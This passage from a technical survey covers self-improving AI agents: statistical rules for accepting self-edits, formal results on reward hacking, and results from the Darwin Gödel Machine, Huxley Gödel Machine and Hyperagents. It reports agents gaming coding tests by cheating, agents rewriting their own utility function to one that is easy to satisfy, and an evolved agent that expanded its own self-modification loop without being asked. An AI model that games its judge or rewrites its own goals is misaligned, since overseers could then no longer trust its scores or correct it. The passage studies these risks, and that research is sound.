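For each attempt, the system freezes the candidate and the current version, then compares them on newly drawn tasks. It can weigh the results by starting with an imaginary stake of 1 and betting a quarter of its current stake on the candidate in each task. The stake grows by a quarter if only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by a quarter if only the current version succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$.

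On the first attempt, the stake must reach 40, which would take 17 wins with no losses. The system can check the stake any number of times without increasing the error rate. But with an ordinary significance test, a researcher who keeps adding data until the test succeeds will accept far too many useless edits.

The guarantee concerns $U(s)$, the expected score of version $s$ on a fixed distribution of tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every change the system accepts during the run raises $U$. The proposals can depend on earlier results in any way, so the guarantee also covers a search that learns from its failures.

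The guarantee covers improvement only under a fixed judge. The system must draw its evidence after freezing the candidate, and it must use the same scoring rule and task distribution throughout. The agent must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the confirmation tasks or the record of the budget, which Wu and colleagues together call the "protected verification layer". Any change to that layer needs its own justification.

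The statistical rule also guarantees less than Schmidhuber's proof would. A target theorem compares all the consequences of switching with all the consequences of continuing, whereas the statistical rule compares only the two versions' expected scores. It could therefore accept an edit that scores better now but makes the agent worse at finding later improvements.

A system can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything, so the cost of recognising a good edit matters as well. Wu and colleagues show that one simple test will accept an edit with a true gain of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of paired runs exceeds

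$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, an 80 per cent chance of accepting a 5-point gain requires about 8,100 runs on the first attempt and 13,100 on the tenth. Better tests need fewer runs, but 50 tasks are far too few.

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that computes integrals numerically and can change how finely it divides them. A search that accepted any edit with a good result on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The search using the statistical rule made none and had a final success rate of 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the first search, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A search that tested each edit at the 5 per cent level, with no budget for the whole run, did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical rule.

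In simulations with made-up effects, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless edits rather than harmful ones. Runs with a budget also ended with lower utility because they rejected more good edits. The budget is worth having if one needs the guarantee, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to produce a better agent.

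A short demonstration also applied the rule to an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 points in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the system installed it and continued training from it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images but was very slightly worse in the fresh comparisons, and the system rejected it. Two attempts are too few to show how the rule performs over a long run.

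The shrinking error rates become a problem over a long run. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of acceptances is finite. To keep improving indefinitely, an agent therefore needs increasingly large or informative tests. Wu and colleagues note that work on approving updates to medical software had already found this loss of power. The same work described "bio-creep", in which a series of updates, each slightly worse than the last, adds up to a serious decline.

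*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. If improvement depends on what arbitrary programs do over an unlimited time, no automatic procedure that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and find every available improvement. The Gödel machine misses some improvements, as does the statistical rule, which also allows a small chance of error. The paper also shows that the impossibility disappears if the list of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a time limit, because the procedure can then run them all. However, this replaces "better" with "better on a bounded test", and the test may not measure what anyone wanted.

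### When a higher score means a worse result

More data does not fix a flawed score. A statistical Gödel machine would confidently accept an edit that exploited the flaw.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when this can happen. They consider an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and two reward functions. One is the true reward and the other is the proxy that the designer uses in its place. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

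$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one unit of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 despite doing twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. Some improvements won't raise the score because the kitchen isn't counted, but the proxy never scores a worse robot above a better one.

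This safety depends on the robot having so few options. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others. A robot that cleans only the attic, every other day, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The same two-room proxy now ranks the attic robot higher, although the kitchen robot earns more true reward.

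The main theorem shows that if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small variation on it), an unhackable proxy either gives all the policies the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set.

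The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this theorem. The policies' patterns of behaviour, as points in space, must not all lie on one line; it is not enough that two policies behave differently. For example, if there are only two policies and their true values differ, a proxy that ranks one above the other can only match the true ranking or reverse it.

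The finite case is of limited help, even though a search has only ever produced finitely many versions of an agent, because the designer has to choose the score before knowing which versions the search will produce. If the robot can only clean the attic or do nothing, a proxy that counts only the attic is perfect. That proxy becomes hackable once the robot learns to clean the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues warn against reading too much into hackability, which means that a harmful exchange exists somewhere in the set, not that a search will find it. Their definition counts even tiny or very unlikely reversals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than some base policy. For a self-improving agent, the natural base is the version it started from.

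### Whether every fixed judge eventually fails

The robot's proxy became hackable when the robot became more capable. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which draws on the training of the Qwen language models, concludes more generally that no fixed reward function stays effective as an agent's capability grows, so the judge has to evolve with the agent.

People cannot fully state what they want, and often notice a requirement only when something violates it, so any judge checks a proxy for what they want. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, are easy to run and fairly hard to game, but cover only a small part of what the user wanted. A language model can judge more of it, but a stronger model can learn to exploit that judge. Human experts are accurate and hard to fool, but there are too few to mark millions of attempts. Training reinforces whatever scores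 well, including outputs that exploit the proxy's gaps. Even without such exploitation, the scores may stop being informative because nearly everything passes.

The team's experiments support part of this. When the team added a quality check and a monitor of the agent's behaviour to a set of coding tests, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The old judge was clearly inadequate and the new one was better, but the experiment does not show whether the new one will eventually fail too.

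The theory cited for the general claim does not fully support it. The Qwen Team cites Skalse and colleagues for the view that reward hacking is an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation, but Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem applies equally to weak and strong agents, so it cannot explain why a judge would get worse as the agent improves. It also applies to an evolving judge, as long as the judge is still a program.

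The claim holds only if the judge makes mistakes, a more capable agent can produce outputs that exploit them, and the search is thorough enough to find those outputs. These conditions are plausible for coding tests and model judges. They do not hold for a proof checker, which is equally reliable for brilliant and weak mathematicians, provided that the theorem it checks is the one people care about.

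*Grounded Scaling* (2026) states a proposition, under explicit assumptions, that training which optimises exactly for a judge's verdicts has an error floor that further training cannot remove. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for instance, a standard inequality allows the judge's average reward to differ from the true average by up to 0.1.

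In this model the judge stays equally good forever, because $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the agent. The Qwen Team in effect claims that $\varepsilon$ grows as agents learn to produce outputs unlike those on which the judge was tested. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer will probably differ from one judge to another.

### Agents that can change their own utility

If judges do need to change, it matters who decides on the change. An agent that can rewrite all of its own code might be able to rewrite its utility function too.

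Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that such an agent's choice depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future. Let $u_k$ be the agent's utility function at step $k$ and $h_k$ everything that has happened by then. At step $t$ the agent could value a plan in either of these ways:

$$V_{\text{present}} = E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} u_t(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{future}} = E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} u_k(h_k)\right]$$

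An agent that uses $V_{\text{present}}$ judges every future step by its current utility function, and it has no reason to alter that function. An agent that uses $V_{\text{future}}$ judges each step by the utility function it will have at that step, which gives it a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose a coding agent will repair 30 programs a day for ten days, and its utility is the number of repairs. It could switch to a utility function that adds 100 a day whatever happens, after which it would stop working. Under its present utility function, switching is worth 0 and not switching is worth 300. Under the new one, switching is worth 1,000. A Gödel machine uses its present utility function to decide whether to switch.

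The agent must also foresee how the switch would affect its behaviour. Suppose it uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep repairing programs whatever its goal is. It then expects 300 repairs either way, so it might switch by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both uses its current utility function and anticipates the consequences of changing it.

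An agent has reason to keep its goal because a later self with a different goal would usually serve the present one badly, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will never change it. If someone offered to repair 1,000 programs in return for a change to the agent's utility function, accepting would be the better choice by its present utility function.

Systems built on language models face a version of this choice when they decide which judge scores which agent. Suppose the current judge gives the current agent 60 and a candidate agent 55, but the candidate comes with a new judge that gives it 80. A system using its present utility compares 55 with 60 and rejects the candidate, while one using its future utility compares 80 with 60 and accepts it, even if the new judge is only more lenient.

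The second comparison is safer, but it preserves the current judge's mistakes along with its good judgement. If the current judge wrongly marks down short proofs, it will also mark down an agent that has learned to write them. An anchored judge, like the one in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, allows such mistakes to be corrected. If the system treats its judge as an estimate of the outside marks, it can switch to a judge that predicts those marks more accurately without changing its goal.

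### Self-changes that outgrow the evidence

A self-modifying agent can also damage its own ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies this problem, which it calls the utility-learning tension, in agents that learn from labelled examples and can rewrite how they learn. An agent may have good reason to accept a change that raises its utility, for instance by helping it fit its data better, even though the change removes the conditions needed to guarantee that it will learn well from new data.

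A textbook result applies to a learner that has $N$ possible rules and picks one that fits all $n$ of its examples. With 95 per cent confidence, that rule's error rate on new examples is at most $(\ln N + \ln 20)/n$. With 50 examples and 1,000 possible rules, the bound is about 20 per cent. If the agent rewrites itself so that it can choose from $10^{20}$ rules, the bound rises to 98 per cent, which gives almost no assurance. The larger set makes a perfect fit easier to find, so an agent that judges itself by fit has a reason to make the change. The 100 useless edits raised the same problem.

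*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) summarises the main result. Learning guarantees that hold for every data distribution survive only if a single capacity limit applies to all the models the agent could reach by editing itself. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. Limiting only the current model is not enough, since the next edit could remove the limit. The paper concludes that a limited number of human corrections might no longer generalise in an agent that had changed itself without such a limit, which is worrying for safety training.

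This could happen, but a system can lose the guarantee and still be able to learn. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet they generalise well on ordinary data. Fresh tests like those Wu and colleagues use work for models of any capacity, because the system freezes the candidate before it draws the tasks. These tests can show whether a particular version is better, but not whether it will still learn well from the next correction.

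### Generalized Agent Iteration

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) tries to describe ordinary reinforcement learning and recursive self-improvement within one framework. It starts from policy iteration, a classical method that calculates how much reward each action leads to under the current policy, changes the policy to favour the better actions, and repeats. If the problem is finite and the values are exact, each new policy is at least as good as the last, and the process ends with the best one. Both the update rule and the standard of evaluation are outside the agent.

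Yuan defines an agent as a configuration of modifiable components within a system, and learning as a cycle of agent evaluation and agent improvement. Two "dials" then distinguish one system from another:

- Whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent. This separates recursive self-improvement from the classical kind, in which the mechanism is outside.
- Whether the standard that measures the agent is grounded outside it. This determines what Yuan calls the system's polarity, which can be anchored, goal drift or fully self-referential.

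"Anchored" here includes fixed judges, since a fixed benchmark is also grounded outside the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore both recursive and anchored. A self-rewarding language model is harder to classify. Its standard is internal, but the program that trains it on its own grades may be ordinary code that never changes. Such a system would not count as recursive self-improvement on the first dial, although its judge is of the least reliable kind.

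The Gödel machine is hard to classify for a different reason. It can change its standard, but only after proving that the change is better by its current standard.

The proven part of this framework is the older theory of policy iteration, which Yuan notes applies only when the update rule and the standard are both outside the agent. The rest is a classification that gives researchers a common way to compare systems and to state, one condition at a time, what can go wrong with them. An agent would still count as anchored even if its benchmark were full of faulty tests. Yuan calls the framework "a first step" towards a formal theory and states no theorem that anchored systems improve or that self-referential ones fail.

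## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves against a fixed benchmark

Two early language-model systems differed in how much of themselves they could edit. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a utility function and uses a language model to write better code. STOP then runs the improver on its own source code. The judge scores each rewritten improver by how much that improver raises the utility of solutions to other tasks. Useful rewrites were less frequent when the improver received an English description of the utility function instead of the function's source code. *Gödel Agent* (2024) gives the agent wider access. While running, the agent can inspect its own variables and code in memory and add, replace or remove parts of its logic. After each round, the agent itself evaluates whether its logic has improved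 and decides whether to continue.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents SICA, an agent that edits its whole Python codebase and uses coding benchmarks as its judge. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best-scoring version so far becomes the meta-agent, which studies the earlier results and makes the next change. SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people. Each task gives the agent the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem, then runs tests on the agent's changes. SICA had difficulty proposing changes that were both new and feasible. Because each change builds on earlier ones, a few poor ideas at the start could hold back a whole run.

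### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this dependence on early ideas by keeping old versions and returning to them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025; ICLR 2026) started with one simple coding agent. It had a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new version of the agent.

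An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If version $i$ passes a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tests and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The formula gives more weight to versions that score well and have few children. A version that passes half its tests and has four working children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. One that passes 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. Every version without a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen.

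A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report. The parent makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

Testing the child in stages saves money on weak versions. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly as a check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a version attempts another 140 if it passes more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two. On Polyglot, the other benchmark, a version must pass more than 40 per cent of the first 10 tasks to go further.

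The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from 2024, solved the tasks and wrote the edits. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A leading human-designed open-source agent scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

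With a sample of 200 tasks, picking the highest-scoring of 80 equally good versions would add perhaps 8 or 9 points, so luck can't explain a gain of 30. But the sample is narrow, because all the tasks come from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

Polyglot consists mostly of self-contained exercises in several programming languages. Claude again wrote the edits, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, while the chosen agent scored 7 points lower on the full set, so some of its gain on the 50 tasks came from luck or from changes that suited those tasks. Across three runs, the final score averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search seems repeatable.

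### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran three.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

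In the run where the starting agent wrote every edit, the agents that solved tasks could improve but the editor could not. That run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore did not require an agent that became better at editing itself. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that self-editing helped, but the full system also cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with $10,000. One likely reason is that it produced more working versions, 51.3 per cent of its attempts compared with 32.5 per cent, and so did more testing.

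Zhang and colleagues use the last row of the table to show the value of the archive. But that run replaced each version with its child whenever the child could still edit code, regardless of its score. It therefore removed selection by score as well as the archive, and is the closest these experiments come to a run without a judge. The agent kept rewriting itself but hardly improved. A fairer test of the archive is to compare it with always choosing the best version. In that comparison, being able to branch from weaker versions added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

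### What the agent changed, and whether it transfers

Most of the useful edits were ones a human programmer might make. The agent gave itself the ability to view a range of lines and to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. It also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Another edit made it try again if its solution was empty or changed only test files.

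The agents did not see SWE-bench's private tests while solving tasks, but the diagnosing model did, so an edit could have given the agents answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer results are also reassuring, since the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved there. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the starting agent.

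Results varied more when the model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench scaffold scored 59.5 per cent and the original 19.0, a larger gain than with the model used in the search. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0 and 23.0. The evolved Polyglot scaffold hardly helped either Claude model, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the small Polyglot gains suggest that many of the changes made in that run compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

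### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects high-scoring versions as parents more often, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption by comparing each version's own score with the best score among its descendants after a search had finished. On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 and 0.38 respectively.

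The correlation may be weak partly because an edit can affect an agent's score and its ability to improve itself differently. For example, an edit that makes the agent attempt every task three times could raise its score without making it better at thinking of the next edit. Another edit could give it a clearer record of its past failures, which would improve later edits without changing its current score. Part of the weak correlation may also be noise, since a score from a few dozen tasks is a rough measure even of the version's own ability.

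Wang and colleagues therefore propose clade metaproductivity (CMP). A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term, gave the Huxley Gödel Machine its name. The CMP of version $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=E\Big[\,U\Big(\underset{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current archive, $\pi$ is the rule that runs the search, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the archive when the budget runs out, and $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ within $\mathcal{T}_B$. $U$ is a version's true success rate on the tasks. The formula gives the expected $U$ of the version in the clade that the system's final scoring ranks highest when the search ends.

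Nobody can know this value while the search is running, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates it as the share of passes among all the test results in a clade.

Suppose version A has passed 30 of 50 tests and its descendants 10 of 100, while version B has passed 20 of 50 and its descendants 60 of 100. The estimates are

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(A)=\frac{30+10}{50+100}\approx 0.27 \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(B)=\frac{20+60}{50+100}\approx 0.53$$

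If A and B had the same number of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A as a parent 2.7 times as often as B, because A's own score is higher. The Huxley Gödel Machine would almost always choose B.

The estimate averages over the clade, whereas the definition depends on the clade's best member. Suppose one of A's descendants passed 9 of 10 tests and the others passed 1 of 90 between them. The estimate for A would still be 0.27, although A's clade would contain a very promising agent. The system partly corrects for this by giving more tests to versions that do well, so further successes by that descendant would raise the estimate for A.

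Wang and colleagues checked the estimate against the best score that each version's descendants reached. To keep the estimate from including the result it was meant to predict, they left out the version's own results and the whole branch that contained the best descendant. When they gave more weight to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, well above the other two methods. Without the weights, it was 0.87 on Polyglot but 0.51 on SWE-bench, where SICA's measure reached 0.44. The estimate seems to predict descendants' best scores better than a version's own score does, but how much better depends on the benchmark and on whether the estimates are weighted.

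### When to expand and when to test

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version as soon as it is created, and may keep testing a version that has failed nine tasks in a row. The Huxley Gödel Machine decides at each step whether to create a new version or test an existing one on one more task. It creates a version when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions, which allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. The archive therefore grows more slowly over time, and the average number of results per version rises.

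The system chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing options that look good against options that are still uncertain. For each version, it uses the clade's passes and failures to form a probability distribution over the clade's success rate. It then draws a random number from each distribution and expands the version with the highest draw. In the example, draws for A would usually fall within 0.04 of 0.27 and draws for B within 0.04 of 0.53, so the system would hardly ever choose A over B.

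Before A and B had any descendants, their distributions would have rested on 30 and 20 passes out of 50, and B's draw would have been higher than A's about 2 per cent of the time. That small chance matters because the system has to expand B before it can test whether B's descendants are good. As the budget runs down, the system narrows all the distributions and concentrates on the versions that look best.

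The system chooses which version to test in the same way, but uses only each version's own results. At the end, it picks a winner by a cautious estimate of success rate, so nine passes out of ten count for less than 80 out of 100. This caution helps because the system runs many tests in parallel and the easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse.

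### What a perfect estimate would be worth

The link to Schmidhuber's machine is a theorem. Wang and colleagues prove that a CMP oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the true CMP, is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine in their setting. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and nothing earns reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
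- The machine's axioms include full knowledge of the utility function.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit of it.
- Proofs cost nothing.

Under these assumptions, the Gödel machine has a parent, a child and a remaining budget at each step. It keeps one of the two, modifies it and repeats the choice with the new pair. When the budget runs out, it returns either the parent or the child.

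Everything the machine can still produce descends from the version it keeps, so the expected quality of the final agent is exactly that version's CMP. Given an oracle for the CMP of both versions, a machine could make the same choices as the Gödel machine by always keeping the version with the higher CMP, or the parent in a tie.

The proof is short because its assumptions remove most of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, cannot rerun its tests, and loses reward while it searches for a proof. The theorem also assumes an oracle for how the rest of the search will turn out, which is most of what one would want to know. It gives a good reason to aim at CMP rather than a version's present score, but it does not establish how close a pooled pass rate comes to the true CMP, so it gives the working system no guarantee.

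### How the Huxley Gödel Machine performed

Wang and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The starting agent passed 40.0 per cent, while SICA finished at 50.0 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3 and the Huxley Gödel Machine at 56.7. On Polyglot, with two Qwen3-Coder models, the starting agent scored 20.3 per cent and the three systems finished at 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5, in the same order.

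The order is the same on both benchmarks, but the differences are small. On the SWE-bench sample, the final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 of 60 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The published comparison gives one result per system and no spread across reruns. The budget may also have put the Darwin Gödel Machine at a disadvantage. By a rough count, its original SWE-bench run used well over 2,000 tests, since about half of its 80 versions worked and each working version took at least 60 tests.

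The saving in computing time is clearer. The Huxley Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Much of this saving may come from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from CMP. SICA repeatedly hit errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the model.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 207 of which were not in the Verified set. On those 207 unseen tasks it scored 40.1 per cent with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8 for the starting agent and 39.6 for SWE-agent, a well-known human-designed scaffold.

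The paper describes this as human-level design of coding agents, which is fair if "human-level" means a tie, since the lead over SWE-agent on the unseen tasks is a single task. The gain over the starting agent shrank from 8.2 points on the tasks used for selection to 5.3 points (about 11 tasks) on the unseen ones, so most of it seems to have carried over.

One of the evolved agents also rewrote its procedure, without being asked, so that a single instruction to modify itself led to several rounds of modification. This shows that edits to a scaffold can change the improvement process itself. In both Gödel machines, however, such changes survive only if they eventually raise a coding score.

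### Hyperagents and the editable meta-agent

Skill at coding helps an agent edit itself, but skill at most other tasks does not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on its designers' instructions for diagnosing coding failures, and it cannot edit those instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which writes the edits. The meta-agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

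The starting program is simple, with a task agent that makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta-agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and can change any part of the code. The system keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the rule for choosing parents or the tests that scored them.

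Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. On Polyglot, with the same models and number of iterations as the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system's score rose from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent on the 50-task sample and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. It came close to the earlier system's result without using that system's hand-written instructions for coding.

The other experiments trained hyperagents on two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which a learning algorithm uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and the held-out task was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. The scores below are for held-out tasks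 after 100 iterations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, meta-agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
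| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Human-designed baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review came from learning to give answers that the scoring program could read. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. If a benchmark has equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, random guesses in the right format will score about 0.5.

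The same problem affects the ablations. A median of 0.0 suggests that in most runs the fixed meta-agent never produced a readable answer, which makes it a weak baseline. The most informative comparison is with the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had adapted to each task. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. They seem to have matched that version without needing anyone to adapt their instructions by hand.

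The agents changed their methods as well as the wording of their prompts. In paper review, they replaced prompts that told the model to be rigorous with a sequence of stages that used checklists and decision rules. For the robot task, they built up notes on which variables existed in the simulator and how to scale rewards, which stopped the reward functions from failing to compile. The meta-agents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

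Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta-agents had become better at improving agents in general by moving them to a new task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta-agent, gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents, and measured the best one's gain on held-out problems. The starting meta-agent had a median gain of 0.0. Meta-agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also produced little gain, while those that had evolved as hyperagents on tasks involving papers and robots produced large gains.

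The hyperagents came with their task agents, so a good starting point could have explained the result. In a further ablation, however, the meta-agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This comes close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found to be rare, and it is the best evidence among these experiments that a system became better at improving, not just at its tasks.

It is unclear how general that skill is. The starting agent scored zero on mathematics marking because, as in paper review, its answers were in the wrong format. A meta-agent that had already learned to check answer formats would have had a large advantage. Moving it to a task where the starting agent already gives answers in the right format would be a harder test.

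### Stronger models and smaller gains

These scores are best compared with those of other systems that used similar models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0 per cent was impressive for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About five months later, the Huxley Gödel Machine's longer run began with an agent that had only a command-line tool and already scored 53.2 per cent with GPT-5 mini, though on a different set of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites scores of 78.3 per cent on the 60-task sample and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

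A table in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that gains from changing the scaffold have shrunk as starting scores have risen. On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent, which makes its own tools while it works, went from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. MemCoder, which learns from a project's past changes, went from 68.4 to 77.8 per cent. SWE-Pruner, which removes irrelevant material from the model's input, went from 70.6 to 72.0 per cent.

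This is partly because less room for improvement remains. The Darwin Gödel Machine eliminated about 38 per cent of its starting agent's failures and MemCoder a similar share, about 30 per cent, but Live-SWE-agent eliminated 16 per cent and SWE-Pruner 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the systems edit different things and use different tasks.

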